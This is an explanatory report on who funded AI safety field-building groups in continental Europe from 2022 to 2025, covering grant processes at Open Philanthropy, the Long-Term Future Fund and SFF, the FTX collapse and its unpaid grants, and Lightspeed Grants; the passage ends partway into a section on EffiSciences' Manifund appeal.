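# Funders of AI safety field-building in continental Europe, 2022 to 2025

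## The groups, the funders and how grants were decided

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because the systems pursue aims that nobody intended. Field-building means recruiting, training, hosting and connecting people for that field, rather than doing the research itself. In continental Europe it took the form of student groups, bootcamps, hackathons, summer schools and research hubs. Between 2022 and 2025, a handful of philanthropic funders, most of them American, paid for much of it.

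Three funders were active throughout the period. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a Californian grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes mostly small grants. It is part of EA Funds, a donation platform of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The FTX Future Fund was also important until the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, and Lightspeed Grants and the funding platform Manifund were important for a time afterwards.

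### The groups

EffiSciences is a French student organisation that teaches AI safety, and to a lesser extent biological risk, at the country's leading universities. In an appeal to donors on Manifund, EffiSciences said it had reached 700 students in a little over a year, about 30 of whom were already turning towards careers in AI safety research or field-building. Three leaders and more than 20 volunteers did the work. The organisation had enough money to last until the end of April 2024 and sought funding for up to twelve more months. It also wanted to pay for research positions and internships, because it feared that the people it trained would find no work in the field.

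ML4Good began as EffiSciences' bootcamp programme, which taught machine learning and AI safety intensively over ten days. When the format spread abroad, first with two bootcamps in Switzerland and one in Germany, former participants did most of the organising. EffiSciences sought money to help more foreign groups start their own. CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, also grew out of EffiSciences. A Meetup event notice lists Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had led the AI safety unit at EffiSciences, as CeSIA's executive director. CeSIA sought money on Manifund for its general costs and for more AI safety videos with online creators, after earlier ones had passed four million views.

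In Prague, the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) does research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its grants from SFF go through Epistea, a Czech registered association that also receives money for other projects. SFF labels nearly all of this money "general support", so the recipients could choose whether to spend it on salaries, rent or events. In March 2022, LTFF awarded Tomáš Gavenčiak $110,000 for the third Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague, a four-day event for 150 people, or about $730 per person.

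Apart Research has Danish roots but is legally based in the United States. According to *Esben Kran*, Apart's profile of its founder, Kran studied cognitive science, set up a brain-imaging laboratory at Aarhus University and sat on the board of Effective Altruism Denmark. In 2022 Kran went to the San Francisco Bay Area to look for work on brain-computer interfaces, met AI safety researchers there, and founded Apart instead. In a later forum comment, Kran still listed Apart among Danish-run organisations. Its staff work remotely, and its hackathons draw people from around the world.

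Those hackathons last a weekend. Apart Research then supports the most promising teams for four to six weeks in a programme called the Studio, and a smaller number for four to six months as fellows. It reported that by November 2025 more than 5,000 people had taken part in 45 hackathons, and 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. It put the average cost at about $1,000 for a Studio participant, $5,000 for a fellow and $12,500 for a hackathon with at least 300 places, or around $40 a head. The main expense is the permanent staff who turn a weekend's project into a paper, and Apart Research set its budget for a full year at $954,800.

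Of that budget, $47,600 was for Ashgro, Apart's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a project that has no charity of its own. Ashgro handles accounting, expenses and staff matters for AI safety projects. Because it is a US public charity, those projects can also receive money from donors who can give only to such charities. Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, and Apart's payment was 5 percent of its budget.

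### Staff decisions and fund managers' ratings

At Open Philanthropy, a staff member studies the applicant, asks questions and recommends a sum to colleagues who have the authority to approve it. The public notice of a grant is short. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* reproduces one for a $161,280 grant to Apart. The notice gives the purpose (monthly hackathons), an earlier grant in December 2022 and the responsible programme, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, but no reasons or rating. Applicants may learn little more. In the forum discussion *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a member of Apart complained about the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and regretted having had no chance to answer its doubts. That is one disappointed applicant's view, but staff-led grants do depend a great deal on what a few employees come to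 believe about a group.

LTFF also relies on individual judgement, but publishes more of it. According to *April 2023*, the fund's report on grants from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), one fund manager takes charge of each application, examines the budget and adjusts it. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then review the size of the grant. Managers rate applications numerically, and the fund pays for those that reach its funding bar, a minimum rating that changes with the money available.

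The managers' written explanations in the report differ considerably. Thomas Larsen, assessing a research team, asked whether the project would help if it succeeded and how likely the team was to succeed. Oliver Habryka backed a researcher whose direction he doubted because the work had turned out better than he expected. When setting stipends, managers commonly start from about 70 percent of what the person would earn in industry. The fund accepted 37 percent of all applications, or half of those that passed a quick first screening. Its median response time was 29 days.

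A high rating did not guarantee a grant. The same member of Apart wrote that its application was the second-highest rated of those its LTFF manager handled, and that LTFF rejected it because the sum was too large for the fund's stretched budget. LTFF's money also partly overlapped with that of the other two funders. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 percent of it in 2022, and SFF recommended that Tallinn give the fund $564,000 in the second half of 2023. The three were therefore not fully independent sources for a European group with grants from all of them.

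### The S-process

SFF uses its own procedure, the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Several evaluators, called Recommenders, read the applications. Each states how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Tallinn states how much weight to give each evaluator. The evaluators then take turns, through an algorithm, giving money to whatever each values most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They discuss the results and revise their figures, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

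In an invented example of the effect, a donor has $60,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally. They take turns giving away $10,000 at a time. The figures show how much each evaluator values a dollar within an applicant's first, second and third $10,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bootcamp | 10, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Research group | 7, 5, 3 | 9, 7, 4 |
| Hackathon | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 1 |

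Ana begins and gives $10,000 to the bootcamp. Ben gives $10,000 to the research group. Ana compares the bootcamp's second slice, worth 8 to her, with the research group's second slice, worth 5, and chooses the bootcamp again. Ben values the research group's second slice at 7 and the hackathon's first at 5, so he gives to the research group again. On her last turn, Ana chooses the bootcamp a third time because she values its next slice at 6 and the alternative at 3. On his last turn, Ben values the research group's third slice at 4 and the hackathon's first at 5, so he gives his money to the hackathon.

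The bootcamp receives $30,000, the research group $20,000 and the hackathon $10,000. The bootcamp gets half the money even though Ben thinks it is worthless. If the donor had averaged the two evaluators' figures and funded the six best slices, the bootcamp and the research group would have received $30,000 each and the hackathon nothing. If the donor had required both evaluators to approve, only the research group would have received anything.

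The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) system deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator "is excited to fund" over projects that all evaluators are excited to fund, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Open opposition does not block a grant. Two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute, but the recommendation still stood at $119,000.

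The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2024 round had twelve evaluators in three panels, called "tracks", plus a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's figures. Apart's whole $294,000 came from the six-member main track. For ACS, $52,000 of its $64,000 came from the simulated evaluator, which suggests that several people mildly approved of it and few were very enthusiastic. In 2025, however, $689,000 of the $706,000 for ACS came from a single track of three evaluators, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). SFF does not publish individual evaluators' figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether one of the three was responsible. Either way, a group that gets most of its money from one small panel has reason to worry about who sits on the next one.

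### Speculation Grants

An S-process round takes months, so for applicants who cannot wait, SFF has about 40 "Speculators". Each can approve grants alone from a budget of Tallinn's money, typically $400,000. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, such a Speculation Grant can come as soon as a week after the request. Only applicants who have received one are guaranteed consideration in the next S-process round. The fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* contains the same condition.

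SFF normally deducts the early money from the later recommendation, so a group ends up with whichever sum is larger. CeSIA had already received $20,000 when SFF recommended $48,000 in the 2024 round, so $28,000 remained to be paid. A laboratory at the Australian National University had already received $480,000 when SFF recommended $32,000 in the same round, so it kept the $480,000 and got nothing more.

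After each round, SFF tops up Speculators' budgets according to how highly the evaluators value their grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 spends $50,000 on a grant that the evaluators later rate well, and ends with a budget of $249,000. Speculators who want more to give away therefore have a reason to guess what the evaluators will like, although SFF leaves them free to fund projects that the evaluators are unlikely to value.

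### Reading the records

Groups do not always receive the sum recommended for them. SFF warns that some grants may fall through if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to complete. Tallinn can also depart from the recommendations. In 2023 he gave a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $1 million, when the S-process recommendation was $223,000. From 2025 some SFF money came as matching pledges, which a group receives only if it raises outside donations. LTFF recommended $13.0 million between January 2022 and April 2023 but paid out $12.16 million.

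Published figures also change, and some conflict. SFF adds grants to its announcements after first publishing them, and may change a grant's purpose or fiscal sponsor. LTFF's report gives two different sums for some grants. For example, it gives $71,000 for a project on prediction-market regulation in the written explanation and $138,000 in the table of grants. A difference that large could be most of a year's income for a small European group.

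Some LTFF grants never become public. Over the same sixteen months, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants, which totalled $1.41 million, equal to nearly 12 percent of what the fund paid out. Some public entries omit the recipient's name, including a February 2022 grant of $32,568 for "AI safety field-building", which could have gone to a recipient in any country. LTFF also often lists a person rather than an organisation, as with Gavenčiak and the Prague summer school. Any total for a European group is therefore a minimum for what LTFF awarded it.

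In the 2024 round, SFF named Epistea as the receiving charity for $774,000, of which $64,000, about 8 percent, was for ACS. The rest included $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in California, $131,000 for Sentinel, which watches for early signs of global catastrophes, and $74,000 for Simplex, a research group that studies the inner workings of AI models. Counting the whole sum as Czech field-building would overstate ACS's share twelvefold, and ACS is itself mainly a research group.

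The same had happened on a smaller scale in the second half of 2023, when SFF recommended $186,000 through Epistea for PIBBSS, a fellowship programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. By 2025 PIBBSS and the AI Futures Project each had their own receiving charity. SFF recommended $864,000 through Epistea that year, of which $706,000 was for ACS and the rest for two smaller projects, Live Theory and Amplifying AI Safety. The reverse problem arises with Apart, because SFF lists Ashgro as Apart's receiving charity, and a count by the charity's country would put all of Apart's SFF money in the United States.

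## 2022: FTX grants to European groups and the collapse

Groups in continental Europe could get substantial grants in 2022 without money from FTX. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), the LTFF report on the second half of that year, lists $305,000 to EA Switzerland for the PIBBSS fellowship, about a seventh of everything the fund distributed in the period. Fellows spent ten to twelve weeks of the summer on projects that AI safety mentors had selected, such as studying the connections between evolution and AI safety.

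Evan Hubinger, the fund manager who assessed the application, based his decision mainly on the mentors who wanted to take part. He worried that fellows with little background in AI safety or effective altruism would leave the field after the summer. The fund approved the application partly to find out how many would stay.

In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $425,000 of Jaan Tallinn's money for ACS in Prague. This was the seventh largest of the 32 recommendations listed, and about 5 percent of the $8.6 million total. Five evaluators took part in that S-process round.

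The money went through Epistea. According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, Jan Kulveit and others had founded it in 2019 to research and teach rationality, but the pandemic stopped their workshops and most of the staff left. In 2022 Irena Kotíková needed a fiscal sponsor for her own projects, and she and Kulveit turned Epistea into an umbrella organisation, which she led. It ran a coworking house in Prague called Fixed Point and, that autumn, the first Prague Fall Season, which gathered people and events in one place for a limited time.

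*A New Model for Global Community Building*, a summary of a talk about the season, reports 27 residents who stayed about nine weeks on average, some 150 visitors and more than 70 events. Residents' and visitors' interests included AI safety, animal welfare, forecasting and pandemic preparedness. Epistea still had no institutional funder when it announced its new form. It relied on project money and overhead fees from other projects, so the large grant to ACS did not make Epistea, its host, financially secure.

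### How the Future Fund gave money away

The FTX Future Fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. Fortune (2022) reported that, at its launch in February 2022, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million within a year, and possibly $1 billion. The lower figure was more than eleven times what SFF recommended in its first round of that year.

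Much of the fund's effort went into regranting, which means giving individuals a budget to make or recommend grants on a funder's behalf. In *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), the FTX Future Fund explained that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities. The programme began with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by early April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. By then, more than 60 other people could recommend grants but had no budget.

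Regrantors sent each proposal to the fund, whose staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community. Staff typically approved proposals within 72 hours, far faster than LTFF or the S-process. The fund also paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, and part of that pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects. Regrantors therefore had a reason to look for groups that were just starting.

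The fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. This kept them from being flooded with requests, but groups outside their networks could not know whom to approach. Those groups could instead apply through the open call, which ran for three weeks from 28 February 2022. It drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund supported 69 of them, or about 4 percent. The fund's staff concluded that the call had gone somewhat worse than they expected and that their other work produced more than twice as much value for the time it took. They did not plan to repeat it in the following months.

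*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) gives a total of 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The averages below come from dividing these figures.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |
| Staff decisions | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

Forty-one grants and investments of at least $500,000 made up most of the total, at $109 million, while 119 of less than $50,000 came to $2 million. Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 grants and about $20 million. By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million.

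### The European grants

Three of the grants went to field-building groups with roots in continental Europe, although only Apart worked solely on AI safety.

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | Promoting research on AI safety, biosecurity and climate change among French students and academics, and building a community around it |
| Apart Research | $95,000 | Creating an organisation to share AI safety research ideas and teaching materials, and to bring new people into the field |
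| Effective Altruism Office Zurich | $52,000 | Renting and furnishing an office for a year |

Together the grants come to $282,000, about 0.2 percent of what the fund had committed by June. The sums were large for the groups. Apart's grant paid for its creation, and EffiSciences' was fourteen times the $9,600 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the group's student programmes. The fund listed Apart's money as a regrant but said it had recommended the EffiSciences grant itself, so the EffiSciences application must have come through the open call or the fund's staff.

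Other grants to the region are harder to classify. The largest of these, $820,000, went to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva for policy work with the United Nations on preventing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. SFF also recommended $381,000 for the institute in the first half of the year. Olle Häggström of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden received $380,000 for research on existential risk and AI, outreach, supervision and policy work. The fund's list does not break down this sum by activity.

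AI Safety Camp, which brings people together to work on AI safety projects, received $290,000 for its two directors' salaries and the logistics of a physical camp. The talk summary on the Prague Fall Season lists AI Safety Camp among the events, which suggests that some of this money paid for activity in Prague. The amount is unclear, so the grant should not be counted in a European total.

The dates of these grants are also uncertain. The surviving copy of the fund's list dates every entry 27 July 2022, which is probably when somebody copied it. The fund opened in late February, so the grants on the list were made within about five months.

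### The château at Hostačov

The list omits a much larger grant to a Czech organisation. In July 2022 the FTX Foundation gave $4.5 million to the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), an educational non-profit. About $3.5 million of it was reportedly used to buy Hostačov, a château in the Czech highlands that had been operating as a hotel.

After FTX collapsed, the Czech news site iRozhlas reported that the grant was worth 107 million crowns. Forbes also reported on the grant in early 2023 and found that the foundation did not appear to have disclosed it, according to an excerpt quoted by Balloon Juice, an American political blog. The fund's published list of grants is therefore an incomplete record of FTX funding in Europe.

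Kotíková, who had just taken over Epistea, applied for the grant. ESPR's chairman explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that ESPR acted only as fiscal sponsor. ESPR already had the legal determination needed to receive tax-exempt money from an American foundation. A separate company owned the property, and ESPR did not help run it.

The chairman imagined workshops where officials and researchers would practise weighing uncertain evidence, for example before regulating AI. The château could house about 60 people and was ready to use, while cheaper buildings needed years of reconstruction. The chairman also said it had cost much less than comparable venues in Oxford and near Berkeley, but gave no prices.

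Kotíková told Forbes that the château was not intended as an effective altruism project, according to a summary of the Forbes report by the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato. She and the chairman described it as a general events venue where AI would be one subject among several. Counting the $4.5 million as AI safety field-building would therefore be a mistake, and a large one, since it is sixteen times the combined grants to EffiSciences, Apart and the Zurich office.

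A forum member publicly urged Kotíková and ESPR to return the money, arguing that Bankman-Fried had by then admitted to mixing customers' money with the company's own and that the movement should not profit from it. The member also objected that nobody had announced the purchase. Kotíková answered that she knew of no legal way to send money "back to FTX" that would reliably reach the customers who had lost it. She said she would wait for the bankruptcy proceedings and meanwhile had a responsibility to the staff and the property. The chairman added that a Czech non-profit probably could not lawfully take a donation made for a specific purpose and send it to a private company in the Bahamas.

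These replies reasonably explain not repaying at once, but they explain the secrecy less well. The chairman said it would have been odd to announce the purchase before it was complete, and that it appeared in the property registry in mid-October. The critic replied that this still left October, November and December for an announcement. Kotíková said she had always planned to announce it, but wanted to finish adapting the building first.

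It was unclear whether the money could be claimed in the bankruptcy. The grant agreement came from FTX Philanthropy Inc., later renamed the FTX Foundation, which was not among the companies in the bankruptcy case. Kotíková said that nobody had yet established the money's original source. There is no known public report of a lawsuit, settlement or repayment over the château. The château was still used as a venue in 2026. Hostačov's *Programming from July through early September 2026* advertises a July residency on technology, philosophy and complex systems, timed so that people could move between it and the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague.

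### The collapse and the unpaid grants

The Future Fund's leadership resigned on the night of 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In a joint post reported by Fortune, the team warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". An announced grant might therefore be paid only in part or not at all. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, was still waiting for two-thirds of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation.

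Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported that a Cambridge student had dropped out after an FTX grant fell through. Other recipients had already been paid and were trying to return the money before anyone could order them to.

They feared a clawback, in which the managers of a bankrupt company's estate recover money it paid out before the bankruptcy. The estate is what the company owns or can recover, and the managers use it to repay creditors. MalaysiaNow (2023), which carried the same Reuters report, said that payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing could be clawed back. For FTX, that period began in mid-August 2022. On 5 February 2023, FTX asked recipients of money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who did not. The request did not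 name the Future Fund.

EffiSciences and Apart were on the fund's list by late July, so FTX may have paid them before the 90 days began, but the estate could still have sought the money. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and passed it on to other charities in May 2022. The estate still pursued it, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several effective altruism organisations, announced in *EV updates* that its British and American entities had paid the estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

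Some recipients decided to return their grants long before any settlement. Eight days after the bankruptcy filing, Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, announced in *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) that it was returning a $30,000 regrant for a workshop. SFF had recommended $397,000 for Topos earlier that year, so it could absorb the loss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American AI safety group, intended to return $1.25 million. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap, but a young group that had already spent its grant on salaries could not do the same.

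Waiting had risks too. The estate later took one grantee to court. The grantee's head admitted leaving some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023. Every lawyer the grantee consulted had advised delay because it was unclear whether the estate could settle yet.

Small recipients were less likely to be sued. When the FTX estate's lawyers asked the court to approve the settlement with Effective Ventures' American entity, they said that suing many of the smaller groups and people to whom that entity had passed FTX money would cost more than it was worth. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a recipient of $33,000 concluded that any legal obligation to repay had expired in 2024, but still thought it wrong to keep the roughly $6,000 unspent.

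There is no known public record of how much FTX had paid EffiSciences and Apart by November 2022, or of either group returning any of it. Both would have struggled to meet a demand for full repayment. Apart would have owed more than the $89,000 that Open Philanthropy gave it for hackathons, and EffiSciences would have owed $135,000, while its known grant from Open Philanthropy was $9,600.

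## 2023: who paid after FTX

After FTX collapsed, European groups had to turn to funders who were becoming more selective. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to longtermist projects, which aim to improve the long-term future and include work on AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, warned that it would have to raise its bar for funding because it now had more projects to choose from. The pause ended in January 2023 (Karnofsky, 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*). According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Open Philanthropy still planned to increase its total giving to $700 million in 2023, from $650 million. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was in a much weaker position because it had almost no reserves.

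### LTFF's higher bar

Applications to LTFF had been rising since before the collapse, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. The fund raised its funding bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available overall for long-term projects. Under the new bar, it would have rejected 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. This estimate assumes that managers' ratings meant the same thing before and after the change.

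By 3 July 2023 LTFF had $992,871 left, enough for about one month at its recent rate of spending. It hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. In the meantime, it put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40 percent of the grants that had passed its new funding bar.

Some applicants could not find out the status of their applications. In a comment on the forum version of the report by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), one person said they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over the next four months without a reply. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. A group planning a summer bootcamp could lose its venue in that time, even if the fund later approved the grant.

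One volunteer organiser suggested offering applicants a third of what they had asked for instead of rejecting them. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, replied that the fund already adjusted budgets but did not want people to feel unable to refuse a grant that was too small for their project. The organiser still preferred 30 percent of a budget to nothing. That seems right for a group that can run a smaller camp or rely on volunteers, but a partial grant is less useful when the main cost is one person's salary.

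### The matching arrangement

LTFF depended on Open Philanthropy for staff as well as money. Asya Bergal chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, where Claire Zabel supervised her. Zabel also sat on the board of the British charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly advised Parikh. A group that Open Philanthropy had turned down could reasonably wonder whether LTFF would assess its application independently.

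In August 2023 EA Funds announced that it would loosen these ties. Bergal would step down as chair, and Parikh would report to a different board member. Open Philanthropy would also replace its fixed grant to LTFF with a match for the next six months, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Zabel said the match was meant to give more weight to the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy, and was not necessarily a strong endorsement of the fund.

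The arrangement made LTFF's income depend on attracting small donors. EA Funds expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would turn into $360,000. LTFF believed it could usefully spend $1 million a month, so it would be $640,000 short. EA Funds calculated that another $213,000 a month in donations, also tripled by the match, would close the gap.

That calculation left out the $3.5 million limit on Open Philanthropy's match. Donations of $333,000 a month would total about $2 million over six months, and matching them in full would cost about $4 million. With the limit, LTFF would have had about $5.5 million of the $6 million it wanted.

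Donors responded quickly. By 13 September, fund manager Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), reported about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang thought the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* cites Zhang's estimate from the same month that LTFF was still $450,000 a month short. The two statements are compatible because $3.3 million over six months is $550,000 a month, which leaves $450,000 of the $1 million unfunded. By 21 December, donors had used up the whole match, which means they had given at least $1.75 million.

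LTFF raised its funding bar several more times in 2023 because it was short of cash. The bar peaked around September and was back at its early-2023 level when Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) published *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*. Between May 2023 and March 2024 the fund accepted 19 percent of all applications, down from 37 percent over the previous sixteen months. Its average monthly payments fell from $760,000 to about $488,000.

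### LTFF's European grants

LTFF's two reports name several field-building grants with clear links to continental Europe, besides the one for the 2022 summer school in Prague.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | CHERI, Switzerland | $134,532 | Stipends for students at a summer research residence |
| June 2022 | PIBBSS | $180,200 | More fellows than planned, and a local residency |
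| October 2022 | Jonas Hallgren, Sweden | $10,000 | AI safety groups covering three universities |
| January 2023 | Jérémy Perret, France | $24,800 | AI alignment outreach and field-building |
| March 2023 | PIBBSS | $100,000 | Six additional fellows |
| December 2023 | Existential Risk Observatory, Netherlands | $24,484 | Events with experts, politicians and journalists |
| March 2024 | PIBBSS, through Epistea | $103,822 | A year of programmes, including the 2024 fellowship |
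| March 2024 | Apart, through Ashgro | $272,800 | Salaries and running costs for hackathons and fellowships |

The table has no entries between March and December 2023, when LTFF was shortest of money, and the largest grant came after its funding bar had fallen again. With so few grants, this could be a coincidence. Some European recipients may also be missing, because in the later period 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked the fund to withhold their names. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked it to publish nothing about their grants.

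LTFF has no known public grants to ACS or ML4Good from these years. LTFF usually funded individuals or single projects, while ACS needed money for a permanent research group, so ACS may have chosen to apply elsewhere. ML4Good had another funder, Open Philanthropy.

### Open Philanthropy's direct grants

Open Philanthropy supported Apart in December 2022, a month after FTX's bankruptcy, despite the pause. It lists two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. One was probably the $89,000 that Apart is known to have received for hackathons, which would make the other $41,050.

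Open Philanthropy's total is $35,000 more than Apart's FTX grant, but it was for particular events rather than for creating an organisation. The grants came to about $32,500 per hackathon, well above the $12,500 that Apart later gave as the average cost of a large one. Some of the difference may have gone towards staff.

EffiSciences waited longer for a large grant. Open Philanthropy gave it $9,600 in January 2023 and $205,000 that July. The July grant again supported its student programmes, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the public notice, *EffiSciences — Existential Risk Programs (2023)*. The two grants total $214,600, 59 percent more than the $135,000 from FTX.

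Apart and EffiSciences together received $344,650 from Open Philanthropy, 50% more than FTX had awarded them. This money allowed them to grow if FTX had already paid them in full, but if FTX had paid only part, some of it replaced the unpaid remainder. Either way, EffiSciences had only $9,600 in known new grants for the eight months after the collapse.

Open Philanthropy also paid for bootcamps outside France. It gave €37,098 for ML4Good's German camp in June 2023. Open Philanthropy's notice of a later grant, *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024*, confirms the date. The organisers were still taking applications that month.

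The camp ran from 24 August to 3 September. According to ML4Good's *Apply to ML4G Germany* (2023), participants would spend seven days on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI systems, and build an image-recognition network from scratch. The last three days would cover AI safety research, including how to interpret language models and how to make neural networks resist deliberately misleading inputs. Teaching, food and accommodation were free. Participants paid for their own travel, but the organisers offered to cover it for anyone who could not afford to come.

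The number of participants in 2023 is not known, but ML4Good planned for about 20 people per camp in 2026. At that size, the German grant would come to about €1,855 per person, compared with €2,473 for 15 participants and €1,484 for 25. The €1,855 figure is about two and a half times LTFF's $730 per person for the summer school in Prague, but the bootcamp lasted ten days and the summer school four. Per day, the two grants would be similar, at about €185 and $183 per person.

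In August 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended CHF 45,165, then about $51,248, for the Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp. The award date comes from *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp — AI Safety Bootcamp* (2023), an entry in the grants database of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. The camp combined deep learning courses with lectures, discussions and paper readings. It may have been one of the two Swiss bootcamps that EffiSciences said it had supported.

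Open Philanthropy does not appear to have funded ACS or Epistea directly at this time, but it did support PIBBSS, which worked closely with the Prague groups. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)* records a grant of $239,000 in March 2023 for a summer fellowship for academics. This was more than EffiSciences received from Open Philanthropy in all of 2023. LTFF gave PIBBSS its $100,000 for six additional fellows in the same month, so the fellowship received both grants while the two funders were being more selective.

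### Lightspeed Grants

In Prague, the money came mainly from Jaan Tallinn. In 2023 he was the largest funder of both Lightspeed Grants, a new programme meant to fund projects quickly, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) round in the second half of the year. The two ran at the same time and had similar applicants but different evaluators. According to SFF, Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants and the SFF round $9.16 million. Lightspeed's total was nearly twice what the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out in the eleven months from May 2023.

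Lightspeed divided its awards into two tranches, or instalments. Five of the recipients were field-building or research groups in continental Europe.

| Recipient | First tranche | Second tranche | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | $185,500 | $46,000 | $231,500 |
| Epistea | $40,000 | $189,000 | $229,000 |
| ENAIS | $55,000 | $0 | $55,000 |
| EffiSciences | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| AI Safety Aachen | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

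ENAIS, the European Network for AI Safety, connects people and groups across the continent, and AI Safety Aachen is a local group in western Germany. The two Prague organisations received 87 percent of the $528,500 awarded to the five recipients. Epistea received general support, which it had lacked in 2022. Lightspeed also awarded $126,600 to Effective Altruism Sweden, but for a research project on rationality.

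SFF recommended another $12,000 for ACS, bringing its total to $243,500. Lightspeed had made its decisions first, and SFF took them into account so that the two programmes would not accidentally give an applicant too much. SFF's evaluators therefore knew that ACS was already due to receive $231,500, so the small sum does not mean they thought little of the group. The total excludes any grant from SFF's separate round in the first half of 2023.

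SFF's cumulative list of grants gives a much lower figure. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of ACS*, which copies an entry from that list, shows $58,000 for the second half of 2023. This equals the $46,000 second tranche from Lightspeed plus the $12,000 from SFF. It leaves out the first tranche of $185,500, which was about three-quarters of the money.

The entry for Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, follows the same pattern. The cumulative list shows $55,000, which is the difference between Orthogonal's total Lightspeed award of $493,000 and its first tranche of $438,000. The list therefore seems to leave out first tranches. If so, anyone relying on it would miss $40,000 for Epistea and the entire Lightspeed grants to ENAIS and EffiSciences.

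SFF's table for the round includes $27,000 for "Acs Base Rate Forecast". This was probably an unrelated project, since many Lightspeed entries begin with the applicant's surname and Ács is a Hungarian surname. The $243,500 does not include it.

Lightspeed gave the Prague groups new evaluators but not a new donor. SFF's table attributes all the Lightspeed money to Tallinn, who had also paid for ACS's $425,000 grant in 2022. If Tallinn had lost interest in this kind of work, both programmes would have had less to give at the same time.

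Tallinn's money also supported LTFF, which received a Lightspeed recommendation of $197,659 in addition to the $564,000 from SFF. Open Philanthropy probably did not match these sums, because it excluded donors who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. SFF expected $21.29 million to be distributed in connection with this half-year round alone, most of it from Tallinn.

### EffiSciences' appeal on Manifund

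EffiSciences received only $10,000 from Lightspeed and also looked for money on Manifund, where applicants publish their proposals and anyone can ask questions and donate. Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund lists its regrantors publicly, so a small group without personal connections can find out whom to approach.

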